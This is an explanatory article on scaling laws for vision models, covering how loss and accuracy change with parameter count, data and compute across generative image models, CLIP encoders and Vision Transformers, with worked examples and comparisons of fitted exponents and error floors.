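# Scaling Laws in Vision Models: How Performance Changes with Parameter Count, and Whether the Trend Holds Across Model Families

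## What is measured and which curves are fitted to it

A scaling law for vision models is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates how well a model handles images to its size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known early scaling laws are for text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that prediction error falls along simple curves as models grow. Researchers have since fitted similar curves to image generators, image classifiers and models that answer questions about pictures. These curves are useful because a laboratory can fit one to the results of a few small models and estimate how well a model a hundred times larger would perform, before paying to train it.

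The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the new model resembles the ones used to fit the curve. A curve fitted to several sizes of one design, all trained the same way, may predict the performance of the next size very well but fail on a model that another laboratory trained on different data.

### The models and their sizes

Size here means parameter count, written N. A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts.

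Most of these networks are Vision Transformers (ViTs), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A ViT cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, adds information about the patch's position, and processes the vectors as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel patches becomes a sequence of 196 vectors.

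The standard ViT sizes are named by letter. S has about 22 million parameters, B 86 million, L a little over 300 million, H 632 million, g about 1.0 billion and G about 1.8 billion. The number after the slash in a name like L/16 is the patch width in pixels, which hardly affects the parameter count N but greatly changes the computation per image. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, list B/32 at 87 million parameters and B/16 at 86 million, but B/16 needs four times as many operations per image because it processes four times as many patches.

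The same network can learn in several ways. In supervised training, it learns to predict the category that people or an automatic pipeline assigned to each image. CLIP models learn from captions instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the original CLIP, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), on 400 million images with accompanying text that they collected from the internet. They trained two networks together, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn each image and each text into a vector. Each training step takes 32,768 image-text pairs and raises the similarity of the vectors within each true pair, while lowering it for the roughly one billion false pairings. Because a CLIP model has two encoders, N can refer to the size of the image encoder alone or of both encoders together.

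Self-supervised learning uses no labels or captions and makes a training task out of the images themselves, for instance filling in hidden patches. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) used it in *DINOv3* to train an encoder with 7 billion parameters. They then produced the smaller S, B and L versions by distillation, which means training the small networks to reproduce what the large one computes. Because only the smaller three were distilled, a curve fitted to all four models mixes the effect of size with the effect of distillation.

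A vision-language model (VLM) generates text about images. It usually joins a vision encoder to a language model, called the backbone, which receives the encoder's output as a series of vectors called visual tokens. The advertised size is normally the total parameter count, most of which is usually in the backbone. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) scales the vision part in proportion to the backbone, with about 0.29 times as many parameters, excluding the embedding tables that store a vector for each word fragment. This ratio varies among released models.

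A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. One Qwen3-VL model, for example, has 30 billion parameters in total but only 3 billion active. On a test of recognising image distortions, *DistortBench* (2026) reports a score of 58.2% for a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, all active, and 54.6% for another Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion, of which 3 billion are active. Both used step-by-step reasoning. Whether the larger model scores higher can therefore depend on whether size means total or active parameters.

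"Family" is also a loose term for models of several sizes released under one name, with a broadly shared design and training recipe. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 VLMs from four families and noted that members of one family may still differ in backbone, vision encoder, training data, alignment procedure and how they process images at test time.

### Loss, accuracy and three ways to test an encoder

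Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For most of these models the loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over many examples. A probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Accuracy is the percentage of examples on which the model's top choice was right, and error is 100% minus accuracy. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the loss on that example by almost four fifths but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the correct label was already the top choice.

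Loss can show gains that accuracy does not, and it tends to give smoother curves. But two models' losses are comparable only if both were measured on the same prediction task and the same data, encoded in the same way. Comparisons between families therefore mostly have to use accuracy on a shared benchmark. For encoders, this is usually ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

An encoder only produces vectors, so a tester needs some way of getting from vectors to categories. There are three common ones.

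Zero-shot classification tests a CLIP model without training it on the task. The tester puts each category name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", the text encoder turns the phrases into vectors, and the model's answer is the category whose vector is closest to the image's. The choice of phrases affects accuracy; Radford and colleagues gained almost five points on ImageNet by putting the names into sentences and averaging over 80 wordings, without changing the model's weights.

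A linear probe freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on its outputs, using labelled examples. It works for any encoder, including self-supervised ones that have never seen text. Fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder's own weights on the labelled examples. It usually gives the highest score, but Radford and colleagues preferred the linear probe for judging encoders, arguing that fine-tuning can make up for, and so hide, what the encoder failed to learn in its original training.

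How much a larger model appears to help depends on the test. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained CLIP models on public data and tested them in all three ways. Two of their models were trained on the same number of examples from the same dataset and differ mainly in size.

| ImageNet accuracy | L/14 (304M in the image encoder) | H/14 (632M) | Gain in points |
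|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.3% | 78.0% | 2.7 |
| Linear probe | 83.5% | 84.9% | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.3% | 87.6% | 0.3 |

Doubling the encoder adds nine times as many points on the top row as on the bottom one. Some of the difference is because a fine-tuned model has less error left to remove, but the relative reductions also differ. Zero-shot error fell by about 11% of its value, and fine-tuned error by about 2%. A claim about how many points doubling the model adds therefore means little unless it specifies the test.

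### Three shapes of curve

The simplest curve is the log-linear trend, in which the score rises by a fixed number of points each time N grows by a given factor:

score = a + b · log₁₀N

Here b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. The trend is a straight line when the horizontal axis is logarithmic (100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion are equally spaced) and the vertical axis is linear.

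A power law describes error or loss, and works by multiplication:

error = k / N^α

Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the error by 10^−α, so error falls faster when α is larger. The constant k is the error at N = 1. Taking logarithms of error = k · N^−α gives log(error) = log k − α · log N, so a power law is a straight line of slope −α when both axes are logarithmic.

The third shape adds a constant, E, that no increase in size removes:

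error = E + k / N^α

This curve is a power law plus a floor, E. The part above E is the reducible part. On log-log axes, the curve starts out nearly straight and then flattens towards E. It becomes a straight line only after one subtracts E from every measurement. E therefore has to be estimated, usually from models that have not come close to it.

The meaning of the floor depends on the quantity being measured. For a loss, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, interpret it as the entropy of the data, the randomness that would remain even for a perfect model. Zhai and colleagues note that this interpretation doesn't apply to classification error, but they still needed a floor to fit their ImageNet results, and took it as a sign that the benchmark has a performance ceiling. They also needed a correction where error is high, because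 a model that has learned nothing can still guess some answers correctly, which keeps its error below 100%.

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters has an error of 40%, and the power law's exponent α is 0.2. Each tenfold increase in parameters then multiplies the error by 10^−0.2, or about 0.63. The table shows the resulting accuracy up to 100 billion parameters, alongside two other curves. The log-linear line passes through the power law's first two points. The curve in the last column has the same starting error and exponent as the power law, but 10 of the initial 40 percentage points of error are a floor that adding parameters does not reduce.

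| N | Power law | Log-linear | Power law plus floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 billion | 74.8% | 74.8% | 71.1% |
| 10 billion | 84.1% | 89.5% | 78.1% |
| 100 billion | 90.0% | 104.3% | 82.5% |

The log-linear line ends at an accuracy of 104%, which is impossible. No log-linear trend in a score with a maximum can continue indefinitely, however well it fits the sizes tested so far. It can still describe a limited range fairly well, and researchers use it that way. For example, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* fits its losses with a power law plus a floor, and its question-answering score with a linear function of the logarithms of N and the amount of data.

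The gains in the power-law column shrink from 14.8 points to 9.3 and then 5.9, but every step removes the same 37% of the remaining error. Shrinking gains in points are therefore not evidence that size has stopped helping. A shrinking proportional gain would be evidence of a floor, as in the last column, where the error falls by 28% at the first step and by 20% at the last. Telling 37% from 28% takes accurate measurements over a wide range of sizes, and many model families come in only three or four sizes.

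### Parameters, data and compute

Parameter count (N), data and training compute tend to grow together, but a chart with N on its horizontal axis shows only the first. Data can be measured by the number of different examples in the dataset or by samples seen, which counts repeats. The original CLIP went through its 400 million image-text pairs 32 times, so it saw about 13 billion samples. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at about 6N operations per token. A ViT's training compute also rises with N and samples seen, as well as with the number of patches per image.

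Training the same network for ten times as long raises compute (C) tenfold without changing the parameter count (N). Several well-known vision curves have compute on the horizontal axis. The exponent that Zhai and colleagues report is for C, so it would be a mistake to use it as α in a formula for N.

Cherti and colleagues' results show how easily the effect of model size can be confused with the effect of training data. Their largest image encoder, g/14, reached 76.7% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, less than the 78.0% of the smaller H/14. But g/14 had seen only 13 billion samples, compared with 34 billion for H/14, because the team did not have the budget for more. Their fitted curve, which is based on compute, predicts that g/14 would reach 79.1% after 34 billion samples.

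The number of distinct examples can also limit performance. Their L/14 model barely improved between 13 and 34 billion training samples when these were drawn from 400 million pairs, but improved clearly when they were drawn from 2 billion. Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw a similar limit in supervised training. With 1.3 million images, their L model did worse than their B model. With 14 million the two were about level, and the full advantage of the larger models appeared only with about 300 million.

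The opposite mistake, crediting size with too much, is probably more common. Laboratories often give their larger models more data, or better data. In the earlier example with α = 0.2, if each tenfold larger model also gets a better dataset that by itself cuts error by a tenth, error is multiplied by 0.57 at each step instead of 0.63. The points still lie on a perfect power law, so plotting them against N alone would give an exponent of about 0.25, with no sign that the data had contributed. Only an experiment that varies one quantity at a time can separate the two effects, and for most released families nobody outside the laboratory can run it.

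The separation is even harder between families. *Beyond Encoder Accumulation* (2026) compares three encoders of about 305 million parameters, from the CLIP, EVA-02 and SAM families, each used as the only vision encoder in a VLM, and finds that their scores differ by more than ten points. A formula whose only input is N would predict the same score for all three.

Researchers draw different conclusions from results like these. Some hold that performance improves smoothly and predictably with size, as Henighan and colleagues found for the loss of image generators. Others hold that data, training method and network shape matter more than size, so N alone is a poor guide to how a model from a different family will perform. A third view is that size stops helping on some visual tasks. Error may level off at a floor, which *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) estimates for each task, or larger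 models in a family may do worse than smaller ones, as Saxena and colleagues report for certain categories of question.

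## The view that loss falls smoothly with size: generative image models

The strongest evidence that performance improves smoothly with size comes from models that generate images. These models can learn from any picture, labeled or not, so researchers have plenty of data to train even the larger ones. Researchers can also plot the loss itself instead of a benchmark score.

### The language-model law

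The method came from text. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a pure power law:

L(N) = (Nc / N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076

Here L is the loss in nats per token. A token is a word or part of a word, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. Nc is a fitted constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. Doubling the parameter count N cuts the loss by 5%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 16%.

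The formula applies only when N limits performance. The models must train until further training hardly helps, on a dataset large enough that they don't overfit. If the dataset stays the same while the models grow, the gains shrink. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid this penalty.

The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. This allowed Kaplan and colleagues to plot loss against N alone. Their formula has no floor, although they acknowledged that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

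### Predicting images one colour value at a time

Henighan and colleagues, a group at OpenAI with several of the same members, trained the same kind of network on about 100 million images from the web, shrunk to 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value between 0 and 255, so a 32×32 image becomes a sequence of 3,072 numbers. The network predicts each number from the ones before it, and the loss is the cross-entropy of these predictions. The network generates an image by sampling one value at a time from its predicted probabilities and adding it to the sequence.

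For each resolution the group fitted a power law plus a floor:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

L∞ is the floor, called E in the previous section. The first two columns of numbers below are the published fits. The last two are the same figures per whole image, calculated by multiplying by the number of colour values in each image.

| Resolution | Floor, nats per value | Exponent α | Floor, nats per image | Reducible loss at 1 billion parameters, nats per image |
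|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 3.12 | 0.24 | 599 | 4 |
| 16×16 | 2.64 | 0.22 | 2,028 | 28 |
| 32×32 | 2.20 | 0.13 | 6,758 | 356 |

The floor per value falls as resolution rises, probably because neighbouring pixels become more alike and so easier to predict from each other. The floor per image rises because each image contains many more values. The exponent also falls with resolution, so loss falls more slowly with model size on larger images.

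Henighan and colleagues interpret the two parts of the formula with an identity from information theory:

cross-entropy = entropy of the data + KL divergence between the data and the model

The entropy is the randomness that even a perfect model could not remove. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero when they match. Only the KL divergence depends on the model. If a large enough network with unlimited data would match the true probabilities, the floor L∞ estimates the entropy and the reducible part of the loss estimates the KL divergence.

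Nobody can test that assumption directly, but the group checked its consistency by estimating the floor once from the trend with more data and once from the trend with more compute. The estimates were 599 and 602 nats per image at 8×8, and 2,013 and 2,023 at 16×16.

In the 32×32 fit, where N₀ is 63, the reducible part of the loss at 100 million parameters is (63 / 10^8)^0.13, or 0.156, and the total loss is about 2.36. At 1 billion parameters the reducible part is 0.116 and the total is about 2.32. The reducible part has fallen by 26%, but the total has fallen by less than 2%, so a chart of the total looks almost flat. Summed over a whole image, the drop in loss is about 124 nats, so the larger model gives a typical unseen image a probability about 10^54 times higher.

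Henighan and colleagues call their billion-parameter models nearly perfect at 8×8 resolution. By their fits, bringing the reducible loss down to 1 nat per image takes about 2,000 petaflop-days of compute at 8×8, 1.7 × 10^10 at 16×16 and 2.7 × 10^26 at 32×32, where a petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day. Even if loss keeps falling smoothly, getting that close at the higher resolutions would take more compute than anyone could supply.

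Loss also falls smoothly on individual images, not just on average. The group measured the loss of every 32×32 model on each of 1,000 test images. When they plotted a random selection of these, essentially every image had its own smooth curve with a floor. Loss tended to improve most on colourful scenes with people or crowds, and least on black-and-white pictures and plain backgrounds.

### Classification keeps improving near the floor

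To test whether a model near its loss floor still has anything useful to learn, Henighan and colleagues turned their 32×32 generators into classifiers. They removed the output layer, averaged the network's final vectors over all positions in the image, and added a new layer that predicts an ImageNet category. Then they fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32.

Both the classification loss and the error rate followed a pure power law in N. The trend continued through models with more than 10 million parameters, even though their generative loss was already close to its floor. Networks of the same sizes trained only on the labelled ImageNet images began to overfit and stopped improving much earlier. Generative pretraining made almost no difference for the smallest models.

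The group's main explanation is that the last few nats above the floor contain a lot of information about what an image depicts. This is plausible, since most of the entropy in a photograph is fine texture and noise, which a classifier can ignore. They also suggest that generative training may keep large networks from overfitting a fairly small labelled dataset. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a flattening generative loss is poor evidence that larger models have stopped being more useful.

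They also trained models to generate an image from a caption, and measured how much information about the image the model took from the text. This quantity improved just as steadily, following a log-linear trend in N, but much too slowly to be of practical use. The largest models used about 10% of the information in the caption, and they estimated that using 20% would take around 3 trillion parameters.

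### Weak points in the fits

The formula for L(N) assumes fully trained models, but the largest ones had not converged. Their measured losses are therefore somewhat higher than they would be after longer training, which can distort the fitted floor and exponent. Henighan and colleagues trust the floors from their compute curves more, which don't require convergence.

The smallest models, with about 10,000 parameters, did worse than the trend, especially on larger images. The group suspected that such a small network cannot keep track of positions in a sequence of 3,072 values. The law also describes networks with a nearly optimal ratio of width to depth, which was about ten times lower for images than for language.

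N in these fits excludes the embedding parameters, which are the stored vectors for tokens and positions. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded them because doing so gave cleaner curves. That choice strongly affected a different result, the best way to allocate training compute.

### The best size for a training budget

With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens because it needs more operations for each one. Loss is lowest at an intermediate size. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best size for language models grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Henighan and colleagues found exponents between 0.64 and 0.75 for images and video, and summarised them as about 0.7.

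With an exponent of 0.7, ten times as much compute should be used to train a model five times as large on twice as much data. Both groups concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size.

Henighan and colleagues noticed that their own trends could not all continue. They had one formula for loss at a given amount of data and another for loss at a given amount of compute. If both are extended far enough, the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows for the number of tokens used. At least one of these formulas, or the rule for the best model size that connects them, must fail before that point.

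Hoffmann and colleagues then revised the rule for language in 2022, in work known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. They found an exponent of 0.50, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times larger and about 3.2 times as much data. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, show how the rule follows from Chinchilla's formula for the loss, which has a separate term for data:

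L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are fitted constants. Since C is about 6ND, one can replace D with C / 6N. As N grows, the size term then shrinks and the data term grows. The loss is lowest where a small change in N alters the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, and solving for that point gives

best N ∝ C^(β / (α + β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is exactly 0.5. Chinchilla's published constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give 0.46. A reanalysis by the research organisation Epoch AI gives 0.51.

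Pearce and Song trace most of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the missing embedding parameters. These are a large share of the total in small language models, and make up half of it when there are about 10 million other parameters. Leaving them out makes the smallest models appear much smaller than they are, and the best size appear to grow faster than it does. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, counted only non-embedding parameters, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five real models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. These models had at most 4.6 million parameters, but the effect should be largest in that range.

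### Whether the correction applies to images

An image model should need less correction for embedding parameters than a language model, because it has 256 possible colour values rather than tens of thousands of tokens. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, applied Pearce and Song's method to the image laws. By their conversion formula, a 32×32 model with 10,000 non-embedding parameters has about 54,000 embedding parameters, while embeddings add only about 1% to a model with 100 million non-embedding parameters.

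Finzi and colleagues did this refit without retraining the models. They generated points from Henighan's published compute curves, converted them to total parameters and fitted the curves again. The table compares the results. The refitted exponents for the best size come from putting their α and β into the formula above.

| Resolution | Best-size exponent, original | Best-size exponent, refitted | Floor, original compute fit | Floor, refitted |
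|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 3.13 | 3.14 |
| 16×16 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 2.64 | 2.68 |
| 32×32 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 2.21 | 2.30 |

The correction lowers all three exponents, but none gets close to 0.5. The way of counting parameters therefore explains much less of the result for images than for language.

The refit also gives larger values of α: 0.33, 0.31 and 0.26 in order of resolution. Finzi and colleagues calculated these from the compute curves, whereas Henighan and colleagues fitted the original 0.24, 0.22 and 0.13 to model size, so the new values are not direct corrections. The change in the 32×32 floor is more informative. Henighan's size formula predicts a loss of 2.29 at 10 billion parameters, which is below the refitted floor of 2.30. The refit, though based on the same experiments, therefore implies that no model of any size could reach that loss. The 26% reduction in the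 worked example depends on the original floor being right.

New experiments on a different kind of generator do support an exponent near 0.5. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained six text-to-image diffusion models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters. A diffusion model is trained on images mixed with random noise and learns to estimate the direction from the noise to the image. To generate an image, it starts with pure noise and follows its estimates in many small steps. The loss is a squared error, so its values cannot be compared with cross-entropies.

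The best size for these models grew as C^0.47 to C^0.49. At that size, training used about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the 20 text tokens per parameter in Chinchilla's rule. An image token here is one cell of the 32×32 grid into which the system compresses a 512×512 picture. Most ways of fitting the data gave between 183 and 202 tokens per parameter. Fitting the noisier raw training loss gave 227 when the researchers left out the 60-million-parameter model, which was off the trend.

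According to Chickering and colleagues, an earlier study of diffusion transformers by Liang and colleagues, which used less compute, found that model size should grow faster than data. Their own runs suggest that favoring size too much raises the loss more than favoring data too much. With compute held fixed, they doubled the best number of tokens per parameter by using about 1.4 times as much data and a model about 1.4 times smaller, and the loss rose by less than 0.5%. It rose far more when they trained an oversized model on too little data.

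The best size also depends on what one wants to improve. One common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Data should grow faster than size for the best FID, but slower than size for the best CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its caption. All these measures followed smooth curves in compute, which is strong evidence for a smooth law in compute. But when Chickering and colleagues tried to fit Chinchilla's formula, with separate terms for size and data, many combinations of constants fitted about equally well, so their experiments don't provide an exponent for N.

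### Exponents from other image and video models

Other researchers have fitted curves to different designs. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, built a generator that starts with a coarse version of the image and at each step predicts the whole grid of tokens for the next resolution. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, trained diffusion models to continue a driving video from its first frame. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) covers an image diffusion design called EDM2. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion*, studied compression, which is closely related to generation because both depend on predicting images well. Their loss combines compressed file size with image distortion.

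| Work | Sizes in the fit | Horizontal axis | Exponent | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 12, from 18 million to 2 billion | N | 0.20 | loss given relative to the floor |
| Besnier and colleagues | 11, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion | N | 0.21 | 0.0595 |
| *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* | 120 million to 1.5 billion | C | 0.014 | 0.015 |
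| Li and colleagues | 5, from 68.5 million to 1 billion | N | 0.0147 | none |

The first two exponents are close to each other and to Henighan's 0.22 and 0.24 for the smallest images, even though the data, model designs and losses all differ.

Exponents are comparable only if the fits treat the floor, the part of the loss that size cannot reduce, in the same way. Compression therefore doesn't necessarily benefit fourteen times less from size just because its exponent is about fourteen times smaller. Li and colleagues fitted a pure power law to the total loss, so any floor makes the curve look flatter. For Henighan's 32×32 models, a pure power law through the total losses of 2.36 and 2.32 has an exponent of about 0.0075, compared with 0.13 for the reducible part alone. Kaplan's 0.076 for language also comes from a formula without a floor, and Chinchilla's 0.34 from a formula with one.

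Scaling fits for diffusion models need a loss floor because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so even a perfect network makes errors when it estimates the original. In the EDM2 fit, which includes this floor, ten times as much compute removes only about 3% of the reducible loss.

### Loss and image quality

Tian and colleagues reported that loss plotted against parameter count formed an almost straight line on log-log axes, with a correlation of −0.998. By their formula, ten times as many parameters cut the average loss by 37%, while the share of tokens for which the model's top choice was wrong fell by only about 2%. The larger models mostly gave more probability to the correct token without making it their first choice.

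Image quality also improved, with FID falling from 3.30 at 310 million parameters to 1.92 at 2 billion. Real images from the ImageNet validation set score 1.78, so FID can show little further improvement. Training length also varied with model size, from 200 to 350 passes through the data, which may explain some of the improvement.

A comparison in the same work shows that a smooth curve for one model family is weak evidence about another. Tian and colleagues took a standard 227-million-parameter generator that predicts one token at a time and switched it to their coarse-to-fine method, leaving the other settings unchanged. FID fell from 18.65 to 5.22, even though the new model was slightly smaller, at 207 million parameters. Making their own models bigger later reduced FID by far less in total.

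### A forecast tested at 9 billion parameters

A curve can fit existing models well and still fail to predict the next one, so the most demanding test is a forecast made before training. Besnier and colleagues made one. They trained 72 models of 11 sizes on 10 million video clips each, counting repeats, and kept the best result for each size. With N in millions, the fitted curve was

L(N) = 0.0595 + 0.1041 / N^0.2125

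Its average error on these models was 0.56%. The supply of different clips was probably not a limit, since cutting the footage available to a 135-million-parameter model from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the loss only from 0.0939 to 0.0980.

They then trained a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times larger than any in the fit. The size formula predicted a loss of 0.0746, and a separate formula based on compute predicted 0.0753. The actual loss was 0.0781, which they report as a 3.6% error for the compute formula.

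The forecast came close to the final loss mostly because the 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828. The compute formula predicted that the loss would fall by another 0.0075, but with the 9-billion-parameter model it fell by 0.0047, a little over 60% of the predicted improvement. The larger model had also trained on 12 million clips instead of the 10 million assumed in the forecast, which should have helped it slightly.

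Besnier and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a change in the training recipe. The largest model became unstable, so they had to reduce its learning rate, the size of the adjustment to the weights at each step, early in training. This explanation is reasonable, but it also illustrates a common difficulty with extrapolation, since very large models often cannot use exactly the same recipe as the models used to fit the curve. Because there are no models between 1.1 and 9 billion parameters, we cannot tell from the data whether the recipe caused the whole gap or the curve had begun to flatten.

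The videos themselves improved on most measures but not all. When the model grew from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, FID for single frames improved from 5.61 to 4.91. A similar measure for whole clips was computed in two versions, and one improved from 89.5 to 75.9 while the other got worse, from 33.9 to 37.2. After both models were trained further with the car's path as an added input, the larger model did better on both versions.

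## The view that accuracy rises smoothly with size: image classifiers

The curves for image generators describe a loss, but people who use an image classifier care about its error rate, often on categories and kinds of picture that were not in its original training data. Zhai and colleagues at Google were the first to study whether this error also falls along a simple curve.

### Training from 5 million to 2 billion parameters

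The group trained ViTs with 5 million to 1.8 billion parameters on datasets of 1 million to 3 billion images. They measured compute in TPUv3 core-days, where one core-day is the work one core of a Google TPUv3 chip does in a day. The runs took from less than one core-day to more than 10,000.

The largest dataset, JFT-3B, belongs to Google and isn't public. A semi-automatic pipeline labeled its nearly 3 billion images from a list of about 30,000 labels, so the labels are noisy. The group removed 927,000 images that nearly duplicated images in the evaluation datasets. They also repeated the study on 1 million to 13 million images from the public dataset ImageNet-21k to check that the results didn't depend on private data.

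They tested the models mainly by fine-tuning them on ImageNet and by running a ten-shot test. The ten-shot test was a linear probe trained on only ten labelled photographs per category, less than 1% of ImageNet's training set.

The largest model, ViT-G/14, reached 90.45% after fine-tuning, a record at the time. It reached 84.86% in the ten-shot test and 69.52% with a single photograph per category. The fine-tuning record is weak evidence for the benefit of size, because the previous record, 90.2%, belonged to a convolutional network with 480 million parameters, about a quarter as many. The regular fall in error across the whole set of models is better evidence.

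### The fitted curves

For each amount of compute, Zhai and colleagues took the lowest error that any of their models reached, and fitted a curve through these best results:

fine-tuned error: E = 0.09 + 0.26 · (C + 0.01)^−0.35

ten-shot error: E = 0.12 + 0.63 · (C + 0.52)^−0.32

E is the ImageNet error as a fraction, and C is pretraining compute in TPUv3 core-days. The first constant, 0.09 or 0.12, is the floor. The second scales the reducible error, which is the part above the floor. In the fine-tuning formula this constant is 0.26, almost exactly the reducible error after one core-day. The exponent −0.35 means that ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^−0.35, or 0.45.

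The small number added to C stops the curve from going to infinity as compute approaches zero. With it, the ten-shot formula predicts an error of 90% for an untrained model, which is possible. The fine-tuning formula predicts 139%, which is impossible, so that formula makes sense only within the range of the measurements.

At 10,000 core-days, the reducible part of the fine-tuned error is 0.26 × 0.0398, or about 1.0%, and the total error is about 10.0%. At 100,000 core-days, the reducible part is 0.26 × 0.0178, or about 0.5%, and the total is 9.5%. Ten times the compute removes more than half of the reducible error but only about half a percentage point of the total. The ten-shot test has more room for improvement, and its predicted error falls from 15.3% to 13.6% over the same range.

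These curves show how error changes with compute along the best frontier, and they don't include the parameter count, N. Models on the frontier get larger as compute grows. If a laboratory trains the same network for longer, its error follows the frontier for a while and then levels off above it. The exponent of −0.35 therefore combines the effects of size, data and training time.

The frontier was close to a pure power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute. It flattened at the high end of compute, where the largest models began to perform worse than the power law predicted.

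On ImageNet-21k the same kind of formula fitted the ten-shot results, with different constants:

E = 0.24 + 0.96 · (C + 1.57)^−0.61

The error floor is twice as high on the same test. Wrong labels in ImageNet may explain part of either floor, but they can't explain the difference between them. Some of the 24% must come from the smaller pretraining dataset, and increasing model size would not remove that part.

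Few-shot tests on pets, birds and the small images of CIFAR-100 gave similar curves. The fit was poorer for pets, and the group wrote that "maybe the models are not ideal or the law is not universal". They also warned that their conclusions might not hold for larger models or for networks other than ViTs.

### What the results show about size

The published tables allow a comparison by parameter count because many of the models saw the same number of images. The table below gives the ten-shot ImageNet error after each model had seen about 16 billion images, or about 20 billion for ViT-G/14.

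| Model | N | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti/16 | 5.5 million | 48.4% | 48.1% | 47.8% | 47.9% |
| S/16 | 22 million | 33.5% | 32.5% | 32.6% | 32.4% |
| B/16 | 86 million | 29.5% | 23.7% | 23.3% | 23.2% |
| L/16 | 303 million | 32.8% | 21.3% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| g/14 | 1.0 billion | – | – | – | 15.7% |
| G/14 | 1.8 billion | – | – | – | 15.1% |

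The smallest model gained almost nothing from a hundred times more images. B/16 stopped gaining at around 300 million images, while L/16 was still improving between 1 billion and 3 billion. With 30 million images, L/16 did worse than B/16. L/16's error was 27.8% after a tenth of the training, then rose as the model overfitted. Researchers who used only this small dataset could have concluded that ViTs stop benefiting from size at around 100 million parameters.

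In the last column, error falls with every increase in size, but by a shrinking proportion. Going from Ti/16 to S/16 quadruples the parameters and cuts error by about a third. Going from L/16 to g/14 multiplies them by a little over three and cuts error by 15%. But subtracting the ten-shot formula's 12% floor from each error leaves 35.9, 20.4, 11.2, 6.5 and 3.7 points for the first five models, which is close to a power law in N with an exponent of about 0.44. Extending that trend to G/14 gives an error of about 14.8%, slightly better than its actual 15.1%.

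This calculation is rough because it takes the floor from a fit against compute and because the two largest models also use smaller patches. But it suggests that error falls smoothly with N within this family when data is plentiful, and that the evidence for a constant exponent depends on the value of the floor.

Larger models also needed fewer images to reach a given error. Zhai and colleagues estimate that Ti/16 must see nearly 100 times as many images as L/16 to match it in the ten-shot test, and about 20 times as many after fine-tuning. They conclude that, with enough data, it is better to train a larger model for fewer steps. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), which extends this analysis to satellite images, stresses their other finding, that large models are still limited by data even with a billion images.

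### ViT-22B

In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) at Google trained a ViT with 21.7 billion parameters, 5.5 times as many as ViT-e, the largest before it. They trained it for roughly three passes over an extended JFT dataset of about 4 billion images.

The usual training recipe failed at around 8 billion parameters. The attention layers, which set how much information each patch takes from every other patch, began to produce values above 50,000. Each patch then took nearly all its information from a single other patch, and the loss rose. Normalising the vectors that enter this calculation solved the problem. ViT-22B therefore differs from the earlier models slightly in design as well as in size.

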